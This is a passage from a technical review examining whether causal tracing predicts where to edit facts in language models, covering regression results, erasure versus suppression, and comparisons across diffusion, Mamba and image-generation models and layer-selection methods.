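Averaged over the 20 combinations, the layer accounts for 61 percent of the variation and tracing adds 0.6 percentage points. The largest gain is 3.2 points, for Fact Forcing with five-layer fine-tuning. The next largest is 2.7 points, for the same task with one-layer fine-tuning. Outside Fact Forcing, no gain exceeds about 1.5 points. In GPT-2 XL, where Hase and colleagues ran only Error Injection and Fact Forcing, the largest gain is about 2 points, again for Fact Forcing with fine-tuning.

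In that case, the layer leaves 36.6 percent of the variation unexplained, so the 3.2 points that tracing adds are nearly 9 percent of what remains. If the relationship were equally strong at every layer, the correlation at each would be about 0.3. The plots for individual layers show a visible positive slope at many of them. So when the edit closely resembles the tracing test, facts with larger tracing effects at a layer tend to be easier to edit there, as the storage hypothesis predicts.

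Statistical significance is a poor guide to whether such a link is useful. Hase and colleagues used an F-test to check whether the regression fits better with tracing than without it, and the p-value was below 0.0001 for 14 of the 20 combinations. Some of those gains in fit were as small as 0.001. With 652 facts in most tasks, each edited at many layers, the test can detect differences far too small to act on. An ordinary F-test also treats the edits as independent, although every fact appears once per layer, so the p-values may be smaller than they should be.

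The amount by which tracing improves the prediction matters more to someone choosing a layer. In the best of the 20 cases, tracing reduces the typical prediction error by between 4 and 5 percent. In that case, tracing alone explains 10 percent of the variation, while the layer explains 63 percent. Hase and colleagues conclude that even for Fact Forcing, ignoring the tracing result and always editing an early-to-middle layer is better.

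The link also disappears when edits are scored on reworded prompts. For Fact Forcing with either kind of fine-tuning, tracing adds 0.002 to the R² for paraphrase scores, which is not statistically significant. The largest gain for paraphrase scores, 0.027, comes from using ROME on Fact Amplification, a task with a clean prompt.

### Is the noised input the cause?

Hase and colleagues attribute the link in Fact Forcing to the noised input because they can rule out the other differences between the tasks. Error Injection, Tracing Reversal and Fact Amplification all raise the probability of an answer on a clean prompt, but their target answers differ. Tracing adds little in all three, so the choice of target doesn't seem to matter. Fact Erasure and Fact Amplification use the same prompt and answer, and tracing adds little in both, so whether the edit lowers or raises the answer's probability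 doesn't seem to matter either.

Fact Amplification and Fact Forcing provide the most direct comparison, because both raise the probability of "Spain" but only Fact Forcing adds noise to the subject. With noise, the gain from tracing increases from about 1 point to about 3 for both kinds of fine-tuning, but only to 0.3 points for ROME and 0.9 for MEMIT. ROME shows a larger gain (1.5 points) on Tracing Reversal, where the prompt has no noise. Noise therefore isn't enough to produce the link with every editor, and the regressions don't explain why it affects fine-tuning so much more than ROME.

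The editors' settings changed along with the task. In Fact Forcing, fine-tuning could move each weight ten times as far as in Fact Amplification, and it ran for 50 steps instead of 25. The looser limit can't be the whole explanation, because single-layer fine-tuning had the same limit in Error Injection, where tracing added only 0.2 points. The extra steps could still contribute. Rerunning Fact Amplification with the Fact Forcing settings would show whether the settings matter.

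A sixth task, raising the probability of "Sweden" on the noised prompt, is also missing. By the elimination argument, the target makes little difference when the prompt is clean, but it may matter when the prompt is noised. If the link exists because the clean vectors already provide a solution, it should vanish in this task, since those vectors lead to "Spain". If noise alone creates the link, it should remain. The existing results are consistent with both explanations, so the safest reading is that the link needs a noised input, which has been tested only with the true answer as the target.

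Fact Forcing has little practical use, as Hase and colleagues acknowledge. The noise goes into the vectors inside the model, so no user could type such a prompt, and the model already gives the right answer without the noise. Teaching it to answer "Spain" when noise hides which university the prompt is about would not correct or update anything. The task is useful only as a diagnostic. It shows that the tracing effect carries some information about editing a particular fact when the edit is of this kind.

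### Erasing a fact

Fact Erasure is the task where knowing a fact's location should help most. An edit that installs "Sweden" might succeed by overriding the stored answer, "Spain", from another layer, but removing "Spain" would seem to require changing the weights that store it.

Hase and colleagues ran this task on 489 of their 652 facts. They left out facts whose true answer had a probability below 0.02, since an edit would have almost nothing to erase. With ROME, the layer alone gave an R² of 0.857 and adding tracing gave 0.858, which is not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.555). With MEMIT, R² was 0.925 with or without tracing.

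These two editors left little variation within layers for tracing to explain, and much of ROME's 0.857 probably arises because ROME can't affect most answers from the last layer. Fine-tuning is a fairer test because the layer left 30 to 36 percent of the variation unexplained, but tracing accounted for less than 1 percent of that remainder. For ROME's paraphrase scores, the layer explained 54 percent of the variation and tracing added only 0.1 points, compared with 2.4 points in Error Injection. Tracing therefore predicted erasure no better than it predicted the insertion of a false answer, and it did worse on paraphrase scores.

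Tracing might fail to predict which layer to edit because the model spreads each fact so widely that an edit at almost any layer hits part of it. To check this, Hase and colleagues picked out the facts with concentrated tracing effects, where at most three layers besides the peak layer reached half of the peak effect. Only 74 of the 652 facts qualified. For these, adding tracing effects raised ROME's R² in Error Injection from 0.927 to 0.929, and the largest gain across all tasks and editors was again 3.2 points, for Fact Forcing with fine-tuning. A sample of 74 could miss a modest relationship, but these results show no sign of the strong one we would expect if the storage hypothesis were true.

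### Why a lower probability is not the same as removal

Fact Erasure is a misleading name, because the task only requires "Spain" to become less probable after one prompt. A language model gives each possible next token a score, exponentiates the scores and divides by their total to get probabilities. Suppose "Spain" has a probability of 0.6 and "Portugal" has 0.1. An edit that adds 5 to the score of "Portugal" multiplies its exponentiated score by about 148, and the probability of "Spain" falls to

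$$\frac{0.6}{0.9 + 0.1 \times 148} \approx 0.04$$

The erasure score would be about 0.94, even though the edit did not change the model's score for "Spain". An edit can therefore get a high erasure score by raising the score of a competing answer, and it could do that at a layer that plays no part in storing the fact.

Patil and colleagues measured how much survives this kind of edit. They used ROME with the Fact Erasure objective to edit CounterFact facts in GPT-J, and the average erasure score was 99.7 percent. Within 20 guesses, taken from either the model's intermediate layers or its replies to reworded prompts, they still recovered the answer for 22 to 25 percent of the facts, depending on the method. Some of those recoveries could be luck, particularly when the answer is a country. Luck is less plausible in another of their tests, where ROME trained the model to give a meaningless reply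 and a single guess recovered the answer for 18 percent of the facts.

The regressions on Fact Erasure show that tracing doesn't predict how well an edit suppresses an answer. We don't yet know whether it predicts how well an edit removes the information. Patil and colleagues used ROME at its default layer, so their results can't show whether less of the information would survive if each edit targeted the layer where the fact traces most strongly. Repeating the regressions using the amount of information recovered as the outcome would test this.

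Research on unlearning, which tries to remove whole topics or documents from a model, has also found that it can suppress information without removing it. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) trained a small decoder to read answers from each layer of models that had undergone unlearning. Asked what year Paul O'Grady hosted a certain party, a Llama 2 model answered 2004 after unlearning, but the decoder at layer 28 still produced the correct year, 2005. In another test, unlearning reduced a score for word-for-word recall of news articles from 56.3 to 0.3, but 75 steps of fine-tuning on a small part of the unlearned text raised it to 41.5.

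Some of the information may lie outside the MLP layers, the only weights that the four editors change. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, erased topics such as Harry Potter from Llama-3.1-8B and then briefly retrained the model on related text. With earlier methods that act on MLP layers, retraining brought accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the erased topics back to 70 to 76 percent. When they edited both the MLP weights and the token embeddings (the starting vectors for each token), accuracy returned to only 35 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Even before retraining, a model edited with one of the MLP-based methods answered 36.9 percent of multiple-choice questions correctly, but only 4.8 percent of open-ended ones. A test like Fact Erasure, which checks only what the model produces after a prompt, would miss much of this remaining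 knowledge.

A model can also infer a missing fact from others. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) gives an example from *Harry Potter*: a model that no longer recalls that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings may still know that both are children of Arthur and Molly Weasley. Lowering the probability of the direct answer does not stop the model from inferring it, and tracing the prompt about siblings does not necessarily show where the model stores the facts about the parents. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) examine whether confining unlearning to particular weights helps at all.

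## Has the result held in other models?

Hase and colleagues ran every regression on either GPT-2 XL (2019) or GPT-J (2021). Other groups have since traced and edited newer language models, a model without attention layers, and several image generators. Nearly all of these groups compared layer averages, which can't show whether the trace for an individual fact predicts how well editing that fact will work.

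### Masked diffusion models

The most detailed comparison is in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, by Haewon Park and Yohan Jo. Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they write from left to right and each token can draw only on the tokens before it. A masked diffusion model learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens using the text on both sides. To write an answer, it begins with a row of mask tokens and replaces them over several steps, usually starting with those it can predict most confidently.

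In an autoregressive model, the last token of a subject's name is the first position with access to the whole name, so it is a natural place to look up facts about the subject. In a masked diffusion model, the first token of "Space Needle" can use the rest of the name as easily as the last token can.

Park and Jo studied two pairs of models, each matched in depth and number of parameters. They compared LLaMA-3-8B with LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model trained from scratch, and Qwen2.5-7B with Dream-7B, a diffusion model that started from Qwen2.5's weights.

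For tracing, they used the facts that each model completed correctly from a set of 1,209 compiled by Meng and colleagues. They followed the original procedure, with a window of ten MLP layers. For the diffusion models, they put eight mask tokens after the prompt and measured the right answer's probability at the first one. All four models showed the same early site, in the early-to-middle MLP layers at the last subject token.

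They used MEMIT to change 500 CounterFact facts in one batch, writing to four adjacent layers. An edit counted as a success only if the model wrote the new object in its answer, which is a stricter test than checking whether the new object became more probable than the old one.

| Model | Type | Peak tracing effect | Best four layers to edit | Successful edits, one-token answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
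| LLaMA-3 | autoregressive | 65–86% | 1–4 | 99% |
| LLaDA | masked diffusion | 17–31% | 4–7 | 92% |
| Qwen2.5 | autoregressive | 69–77% | 7–10 | 100% |
| Dream | masked diffusion | 34–53% | 4–7 | 98% |

Layer numbers in the table start at 0. Each tracing range covers three groups of facts, grouped by the model's confidence in the right answer. Lower confidence doesn't explain the weaker effects in the diffusion models. When Park and Jo compared facts with similar clean probabilities, LLaDA's peak was still only 18 to 57 percent as high as LLaMA-3's, and Dream's was 41 to 72 percent as high as Qwen2.5's. They conclude that the diffusion models spread the recall of a fact over more layers and positions. Yet LLaDA's success rate was only 7 points below LLaMA-3's, so edits can work without large tracing effects.

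The last subject token was the best position to edit in both diffusion models. Edits at the first subject token also worked fairly well, but success dropped sharply at positions after the subject. The two autoregressive models showed similar trends.

Park and Jo moved the four-layer window up through each model one layer at a time and ranked the windows by tracing effect and by edit success. In LLaDA, the two rankings were nearly identical, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because tracing effects dropped after the early-to-middle layers while edits kept working across a much broader range of layers.

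A fault in the tracing test could have produced the low figure for Dream, so it matters that two other methods of locating facts gave the same answer as tracing. The first, gradient attribution, estimates how much each MLP output m contributes to the log-probability of the right answer o:

$$\alpha = \sum_h m_h\,\frac{\partial \log p(o)}{\partial m_h}$$

The sum runs over the entries h of the output vector. The second method, MLP knockout, sets the outputs of ten adjacent MLP layers to zero at the last subject token and measures how far the log-probability falls. The rank correlation between attribution and tracing was 0.90 in LLaDA and 0.98 in Dream, and between knockout and tracing it was 0.95 and 0.98. So in Dream, all three methods give similar rankings of which layers matter for recall, but the editing curve differs from them.

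The correlations of 0.98 and 0.33 are both less precise than they look. Adjacent windows share three of their four layers, so the 29 possible windows in a 32-layer model like LLaDA amount to far fewer than 29 independent data points. A rank correlation also ignores the size of differences. Where nearly every window gives good edits, as in much of Dream, chance differences of a percentage point can reorder the windows and lower the correlation. The 0.33 is therefore better evidence that many layers work in Dream than that choosing a layer by tracing would give bad edits. Dream's best window, layers 4 to 7, is in the same early-to-middle part of the model as its tracing peak.

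Park and Jo could compare only layer averages, not individual facts, because they traced one set of facts and edited another. They also edited 500 facts in a batch, so each edit's success depended partly on the other 499.

When the main tests were repeated on three more pairs of models, five of the six models had their largest tracing effect at the last subject token. The exception was DiffuGPT-m, a diffusion model with 355 million parameters that started from the weights of GPT-2 medium. Its largest effect was at the first subject token, but only 62 percent of edits succeeded there, compared with 91 percent at the last. The regressions by Hase and colleagues couldn't detect this mismatch in token position because they used each layer's largest effect across all tokens.

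Choosing a good layer and token didn't guarantee a successful edit either. On a second dataset, LLaMA-3's success rate fell from 98 percent for one-token answers to 89 percent for four-token answers, while LLaDA's fell from 92 to 27 percent. MEMIT had searched for a value that worked when the whole answer was masked, but LLaDA is a diffusion model, and while writing a long answer it passes through states in which only part of the answer is masked. When Park and Jo included such states in the search and edited the same layers, LLaDA's success rate on four-token answers rose to 73 percent. A low score at a traced layer therefore doesn't show that the model stores the fact elsewhere, because the score can result from how the editor computes the new value.

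### Newer autoregressive models

For Llama 3, the best layers to edit are close to the traced ones but somewhat lower. Yoon, Gupta and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?*, used ROME and MEMIT to edit 1,000 CounterFact facts, one at a time, at every layer of Llama-3-8B. They cited Hase and colleagues as their reason for trying every layer and did no tracing themselves. Layer 1, the second from the bottom, had the best combined score for the original prompt, paraphrases and neighbors. Editing there made the new answer more probable than the old one for all the original prompts and 98 percent of the paraphrases. Layer 1 was also best in Llama 2, where earlier work had recommended layer 5.

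Two years later, *Moir* found the largest tracing effect in a closely related model, Llama-3.1-8B, at layer 4. Park and Jo's sweep of LLaMA-3-8B favored layers 1 to 4, which overlaps both results. The studies used different versions of the model and different editing procedures, so the three-layer gap is weak evidence of a real mismatch. The results do suggest that someone who used average tracing to choose Llama 3's edit layers would choose layers near the best ones.

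The results for Gemma models are similar. *Circuit-Diff* traced facts in Gemma-2-2B and tested MEMIT on eight candidate bands of layers, using the same 1,000 CounterFact records for each. It settled on layers 3 to 10, where disabling the MLPs and disabling attention had the most different effects on the trace. On one dataset of biographical text, however, *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* found that layers chosen by tracing gave clearly worse edits than the best fixed layer in both GPT-2 XL and Gemma3-12B.

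*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared three ways of choosing layers in Gemma3, using an editor for models that handle both images and text. The editor's reliability score was 94.8 when it edited the last three layers, 95.2 when it edited layers chosen by causal tracing, and 96.0 when a separate module chose the layers for each input. The differences were larger on one of the two generalization measures, where the scores were 70.9, 75.0 and 76.3, in the same order. On the other, choosing layers for each input gave the worst result, 91.1 compared with 93.3 for tracing.

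The module that chose layers for each input comes closest in these studies to addressing the fact-level question, because it allows the best layers to differ between facts. Its reliability was less than a point higher than tracing's, and its generalization was about two points lower. But the module isn't causal tracing, so the result doesn't show whether individual traces would have helped.

### Mamba

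Mamba is a language model with neither attention nor MLP layers. Each of its blocks passes a running summary of the earlier text from token to token and adds its output to the residual stream. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) traced and edited facts in Mamba-2.8b, then the largest Mamba model.

Noise can put a model into states it would never reach with real text, so the researchers replaced the subject with another instead. In a prompt about the sport Michael Jordan played, for example, they replaced his name with Pelé's and then restored internal states from the original run. Averaged over 400 facts, the effects appeared in the same two places as in transformers: the last subject token in the early-to-middle layers and the end of the prompt in later layers.

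They then used ROME to edit each of the three weight matrices in a Mamba block, at every layer, for the first 2,000 CounterFact records. Edits scored well across a range of early and middle layers. For two of the matrices, edits above about layer 43 carried over less well to paraphrases. The tracing effect at the last subject token disappeared at nearly the same depth, around layer 46.

This is another match between layer averages, and it has an explanation that doesn't involve storage. In a further experiment, blocking the flow of information from the subject to later tokens did the most damage in the early layers and again in layers 43 to 48. By layer 48, the model has apparently finished passing on the subject information that the answer depends on. An edit at the subject's last token after that layer would come too late to affect the answer, wherever the model stores the fact.

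Tracing was a less reliable guide to which matrix to edit. In transformers, MLP effects occur mainly at the last subject token. The closest equivalent in Mamba was a component called the gate, but edits to the gate's matrix abruptly got worse at some middle layers. Editing the block's output matrix worked best. Its tracing effects were stronger than the gate's at the last subject token, but they were also strong at the end of the prompt.

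Sen Sharma and colleagues suggested that left-to-right reading may cause models to recall facts at the end of a subject's name, whatever their architecture. Later results for LLaDA count against this as a complete explanation. LLaDA learned from scratch to read in both directions, yet its tracing effects and its best edits still occur at the last subject token. Dream is weaker evidence because it may have inherited the pattern from Qwen2.5.

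### Tracing other parts of a fact

The layer with the strongest tracing effect for a fact depends on which part of the prompt the experimenter corrupts. In *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J by adding noise to the words for the relation, such as "is in the city of", rather than to the subject. Averaged over 1,207 facts, the strongest effects moved to higher MLP layers and to attention in the middle and upper layers.

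Wei and colleagues also compared edits aimed at the relation with edits aimed at the entity. In GPT-J, relation edits made with ROME succeeded on all the relation tests but only 31 percent of the entity tests. Entity edits transferred much better, succeeding on 91 percent of the relation tests. Wei and colleagues conclude that models store entities and relations separately. But they did not vary the edit layer, so we can't tell from their results whether relation edits work best at the layers where tracing finds the strongest effects for relations.

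Later work found a similar dependence for general rules. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced the same rules as formulas, verbal descriptions and worked instances. In Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B, the effects peaked in earlier layers for formulas and descriptions, and in middle layers for instances.

Even small changes in wording can move the peak for a single fact. Benz and colleagues traced the Eiffel Tower's link to Paris in GPT-2 XL with three wordings of the prompt, and the peaks were at layers 16, 12 and 20. For the Space Needle and Seattle, two wordings gave peaks at layers 18 and 14. These are a few hand-picked examples, but they show a difficulty with choosing a layer from one fact's trace. An edit should work for every wording of the fact, and the trace may peak at different layers for different wordings.

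Benz and colleagues also compared tracing with editing for one fact, by editing GPT-2 XL to say that Elon Musk was born in Germany. The trace peaked at layer 7, but editing there gave much the same results as editing at the default layer, 17. This agrees with what Hase and colleagues found, but it covers only one fact, in a model they had already tested.

### Image generators

The best match between tracing and editing comes from the image generator Stable Diffusion. Its text encoder turns a caption into vectors, and a second network, the UNet, uses those vectors to produce the image. In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) added noise to the vectors for words such as "Van Gogh" and restored one layer at a time. After each restoration, they used an automatic score to measure how well the image matched the caption.

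Many layers of the UNet could restore the image, but in the text encoder only the first self-attention layer could, and only at the last subject token. The team edited that layer's output matrix with a formula similar to ROME's. These edits removed artistic styles and objects, and updated facts such as who the US president is. The same edits at the other 11 self-attention layers had almost no effect on the images.

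This layer-average comparison gave a very clear result, since tracing picked out the one encoder layer where edits worked. Part of the agreement may come from how information moves through the encoder. After the first attention layer, the words that follow "Van Gogh" may already contain information about the name. Changing only the name's own vector in a higher layer would then be too late to restore or remove the style. The team did not test this explanation.

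The match did not hold in all later image generators. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, again found a single important layer in the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1, but not in the text encoders of the newer SD-XL and DeepFloyd. They therefore replaced tracing with a more direct test, in which they gave a few adjacent layers of the UNet a different caption and checked whether the image changed accordingly. In SD-XL, three adjacent layers out of the 70 that receive the caption were enough to control artistic style. Editing the layers found this way worked in SD-XL and several other models.

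DeepFloyd was the exception. In the direct test, the layers that controlled a fact varied with the prompt, starting at layer 6 for the British monarch and layer 12 for the US president, and edits at these layers largely failed. Basu and colleagues attribute the failure to DeepFloyd's text encoder, which processes text in both directions, so that tokens after the subject also carry information about it. An edit based only on the last subject token misses that information.

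LLaDA and Dream also read in both directions, yet edits at their last subject token succeed. The difference may come from where the edit acts. MEMIT changes early-to-middle layers, and the layers above can spread the new value to other tokens. The DeepFloyd edit acts on the text encoder's finished output, after the original information has spread. If this explanation is right, editing the correct location works only if the edit also reaches every copy of the information that the model uses.

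### The missing fact-level test

No published study seems to have repeated the fact-level regression on a model released in 2024 or later. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* mentions follow-up work that supported the finding in additional models, but its review of that work doesn't name the models or describe the analysis. The evidence for the fact-level result, the strongest form of the finding, therefore still comes from GPT-J and GPT-2 XL.

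Computing time is unlikely to be the reason. Park and Jo report that editing took about 8.7 seconds per fact in LLaDA on one graphics card. At that rate, editing 652 facts at each of eight layers, as Hase and colleagues did in GPT-J, would take less than 13 hours. A repeat would have to trace and edit the same facts, one edit at a time, and include paraphrase scores, since nearly every edit succeeds on the original prompt.

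The newer studies support the weaker claim that an edit can succeed at layers where tracing effects are small, most clearly in Dream. They also confirm that the last subject token is the best position to edit, even in models that process text in both directions. How well average tracing identifies the best layers varies from model to model, and the architecture doesn't reliably predict it. LLaDA and Dream are both masked diffusion models of about the same size, but their rank correlations are at opposite ends of the range. Because researchers can't tell beforehand how well average tracing will work in a new model, Park and Jo, like Yoon and colleagues, chose their edit layers by testing edits directly.

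## How much does the choice of layer matter, and how can a good layer be found?

The most direct way to find a good layer is to edit at many layers and compare the results. Which layer looks best depends on how the edits are scored, because an edit that changes the answer perfectly may still fail when the question is reworded, or distort what the model says about the subject.

### How the scores change across GPT-J's layers

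Hase and colleagues plotted the average of each score at every layer they edited, for all four editors. ROME's rewrite score is nearly the same at every layer except the last, where ROME fails, so someone who judged ROME's edits by that score alone could use almost any layer.

The layer explains at most 1.4 percent of the variation in neighborhood scores for any of the four editors, so the differences between layers are much smaller than the differences between facts. Paraphrase scores depend more on the layer, at least for ROME and MEMIT.

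Essence drift, the unwanted change to the subject's other properties, is generally smaller for edits at later layers, roughly the reverse of the trend for the other three scores. This may be because an edit at an early layer changes the information about the subject that nearly all later layers receive.

Two layers can therefore score equally well on one measure but clearly differ on another. For example, edits at layers 5 and 21 would both make GPT-J place the headquarters of Gazi University in Glasgow. Based on the general trends, the edit at layer 5 is more likely to still work when the prompt is reworded, while the edit at layer 21 is more likely to leave the model describing Gazi as a university.

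The curves also depend on the editors' settings. Hase and colleagues tuned each editor only at layer 6, so a layer that looks slightly worse than others might match them if the editor were tuned for that layer.

### Can one layer serve every fact?

In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Shrestha Datta, Hongfu Liu and Anshuman Chhabra measured how much worse editing works when it uses the same layer for every fact. They call a layer golden if using it for a whole dataset works about as well as editing each fact at its own best layer.

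They edited every layer of GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B with R-ROME, a version of ROME that is more stable over a series of edits. The facts came from CounterFact, zsRE, WikiBio, WikiCounterfact and WikiRecent. WikiBio contains biographical text, and its new answers can be whole sentences.

Their main measure, rewrite accuracy, is the share of the new answer's tokens that the edited model predicts correctly when given the correct preceding tokens. It gives partial credit for long answers. Unlike the rewrite score of Hase and colleagues, it depends only on whether each token ranks first, not on the probability the model assigns to it.

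The table gives rewrite accuracy on four of the five datasets. For the last column, Datta and colleagues chose the layer using about a tenth of the facts and tested it on the rest.

| Model | Dataset | Each fact's best layer | Best fixed layer | Fixed layer chosen on separate facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | zsRE | 1.0000 | 0.9993 | 0.9962 |
| GPT-2 XL | WikiBio | 0.8897 | 0.8256 | 0.8256 |
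| GPT-2 XL | WikiRecent | 0.9974 | 0.9887 | 0.9887 |
| GPT-2 XL | CounterFact | 1.0000 | 0.9871 | 0.9796 |
| LLaMA2-7B | zsRE | 0.9691 | 0.9667 | 0.9650 |
| LLaMA2-7B | WikiBio | 1.0000 | 0.9912 | 0.9835 |
| LLaMA2-7B | WikiRecent | 0.9897 | 0.9792 | 0.9783 |
| LLaMA2-7B | CounterFact | 1.0000 | 0.9995 | 0.9969 |
| Gemma3-12B | zsRE | 0.9997 | 0.9763 | 0.9328 |
| Gemma3-12B | WikiBio | 0.9296 | 0.8538 | 0.8538 |
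| Gemma3-12B | WikiRecent | 0.9991 | 0.9789 | 0.9784 |
| Gemma3-12B | CounterFact | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.9941 |

In ten of these twelve rows, the best fixed layer is within 2.4 points of the per-fact optimum. The exceptions are the WikiBio rows for GPT-2 XL and Gemma3-12B, with gaps of 6.4 and 7.6 points.

Even these gaps exaggerate what a method could gain by choosing a layer for each fact, because Datta and colleagues picked each fact's best layer after seeing the results. Suppose that every layer changes 90 percent of answers, that luck alone decides which ones, and that the luck at one layer is independent of the luck at another. No layer is then better for any particular fact, and no method could do better than 90 percent. Yet picking the best of just three layers afterward would give

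$$1 - 0.1^3 = 0.999$$

and GPT-2 XL has 48 layers to pick from. Real results at neighboring layers are not independent, so the true inflation is smaller, but it always favors the per-fact optimum. The gap is therefore an upper limit on the benefit of choosing layers fact by fact. On CounterFact in GPT-2 XL, the limit is 1.3 points, so a perfect method for locating individual facts could hardly have improved ROME's rewriting there.

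This limit applies only to rewrite accuracy, the measure Datta and colleagues used to pick each fact's best layer. Accuracy on paraphrases has more room to improve, since the best fixed layer for them reached only 80 percent on CounterFact in GPT-2 XL. The study doesn't show how much of the remaining 20 points could be recovered by choosing the layer separately for each fact.

Datta and colleagues also used t-tests to compare the fixed layer with the per-fact optimum. Their table marks the difference as not statistically significant in six of the fifteen combinations of model and dataset, although their text lists only five. The size of the gap is more informative than the test, because a fact's best layer can't do worse than the fixed layer on that fact. The direction of any gap is therefore known in advance, and whether the gap reaches significance depends largely on the number of facts.

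### How the best layer varies with the score and the data

In this study too, the best fixed layer depends on the measure. The next table shows the best layer on CounterFact for each measure, counting layers from zero. Locality is the share of predictions for neighboring subjects that stay the same. Portability is accuracy on questions that require one step of reasoning from the new fact. The overall score averages the measures after rescaling them.

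| Model | Original prompt | Paraphrases | Locality | Portability | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 18 | 18 | 47 | 15 | 16 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 4 | 15 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemma3-12B | 35 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 11 |

Layer 47, the last layer of GPT-2 XL, had the best locality on all five datasets. R-ROME, like ROME, relies on attention in later layers, so an edit at the last layer rarely affects any answer, including the one it should change. Locality is useful for choosing between layers where edits already work, but it is misleading by itself.

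No layer gives good portability. The best layer reached only 45 percent in GPT-2 XL on CounterFact, and the highest figure for any model and dataset was 67 percent. Editing a different layer can't fix most of these failures, so anyone who wants the model to get a fact's consequences right needs a different method or extra edits for those consequences.

Datta and colleagues conclude that which layers are good to edit depends on the model and hardly at all on the data. To test this, they chose a layer using one dataset and edited the facts in another. Rewrite accuracy was on average only 1.8 points lower than when they chose the layer using the same dataset as the test facts, and sometimes it was higher. On zsRE in Gemma3-12B, the layer chosen on WikiBio scored 97.5 percent, against 93.3 percent for the layer chosen on zsRE, which suggests that choosing a layer from a sample of about 100 facts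 can yield a mediocre one by chance.

Some losses on long answers are much larger than the average suggests. In LLaMA2-7B, the layer chosen on CounterFact scored 84 percent on WikiBio, while a layer chosen on WikiBio scored 98 percent. In Gemma3-12B, the layers chosen on CounterFact and zsRE scored 68 and 71 percent on WikiBio, while the layer chosen on WikiBio scored 85 percent. Many layers are nearly perfect on CounterFact's short answers, so CounterFact scores can't be used to identify which of them also handle whole sentences. The claim that the choice of data matters little holds better for datasets with similar kinds of answers.

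### Choosing a layer from gradients

Trying every layer is slow, so Datta and colleagues developed a faster method called Layer Gradient Analysis. It needs no edits. For each fact in a small sample, it calculates two gradients of the model's loss, one for the answer the model gives now and one for the new answer. A gradient records how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and a lower loss means a more probable answer. Writing g for the old answer's gradient at layer L and g′ for the new answer's, the layer's score is the sum of their inner products over all facts i in the sample:

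$$\phi_L = \sum_i g_{L,i}^{\,T}\, g'_{L,i}$$

The inner product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds the results. It is large when both gradients are large and point in similar directions. The method discards layers with outlying scores and edits the layer with the highest score among the rest. One pass through the model gives the gradients for all layers, so the method is about 30 to 60 times faster than testing edits at every layer.

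Datta and colleagues justify the score with a bound on the size of the edit. Take a single fact, and suppose that changing only layer L should lower the new answer's loss by a small amount δ. To a first approximation, the smallest weight change that does this has length δ/‖g′‖. An inner product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so ‖g′‖ is at least φ/‖g‖. If G is the largest value of ‖g‖ at any layer, then

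$$\lVert \Delta\theta_L \rVert = \frac{\delta}{\lVert g'_L \rVert} \le \frac{\delta\, G}{\phi_L}$$

A small weight change in a layer with a high positive score can therefore make the model give the new answer, and a smaller change should do less damage to other knowledge.

The bound is correct but doesn't explain why the old answer is needed. The new answer's gradient alone gives the exact length, δ/‖g′‖, so an editor who wanted the smallest change could rank the layers by ‖g′‖. Datta and colleagues tried this on WikiBio. In LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B, the results were identical to those of the full method, presumably because both versions chose the same layer. Including the old answer helped only in GPT-2 XL, where it raised the overall score from 0.49 to 0.73.

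When the two gradients point in similar directions, a small step that makes the new answer more probable also makes the old one more probable. A high score therefore doesn't mean that the new answer would displace the old one at that layer, either. It more plausibly means that the layer's weights strongly influence answers to this kind of prompt.

### How the gradient method compares with tracing

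Datta and colleagues compared their method with causal tracing and with SaLEM, an earlier method that uses only the gradient for the new answer. They used the small sample to choose layers with each method, then tested on the remaining facts. In GPT-2 XL, with three editors and four datasets, their method's overall score was on average 1.94 percent higher than tracing's and 29.4 percent higher than SaLEM's.

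The new method lost to tracing in only one of those twelve comparisons, on WikiBio with EMMET, an editor that combines features of ROME and MEMIT. There, the new method scored 0.671 overall and tracing scored 0.692. The new method's results were weaker on the fifth dataset, WikiRecent, where SaLEM beat it with all three editors in GPT-2 XL and tracing beat it slightly in LLaMA2-7B. Tracing also did better in Gemma3-12B on another dataset of free-form text.

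The advantage over tracing was largest on WikiBio in Gemma3-12B, where rewrite accuracy rose from 68 to 81 percent. SaLEM did just as well there, at 82 percent.

The published results also allow a comparison with ROME's original default for GPT-2 XL, layer 17 (counting from zero), which comes from an average trace of 1,000 facts. Datta and colleagues don't list this default among the alternatives they compare, but they chose the same layer for WikiRecent by testing edits, and they report how it performed on the other datasets. The table gives rewrite accuracy with R-ROME in GPT-2 XL.

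| Dataset | Tracing on the small sample | Gradient method | Layer 17 | Testing every layer on the small sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | 0.9665 | 0.9851 | 0.9989 | 0.9962 |
| WikiBio | 0.6894 | 0.7484 | 0.8192 | 0.8256 |
| WikiRecent | 0.9622 | 0.9735 | 0.9887 | 0.9887 |
| CounterFact | 0.9420 | 0.9592 | 0.9828 | 0.9796 |

The old default beats both fresh tracing and the gradient method on all four datasets, and it comes within a point of a full test of every layer. This comparison covers only one model and one measure, and it slightly favors the method in the last column, which chose layers directly by rewrite accuracy. But it suggests that the gradient method beat tracing partly because tracing was used poorly. Where the study gives sample sizes, they are only 30 to 120 facts, and the average trace of so few facts may be a poor guide. Editing also supported Meng and colleagues' choice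 of layer, since their own sweep of GPT-2 XL peaked at about the same one.

### What tracing still offers editors

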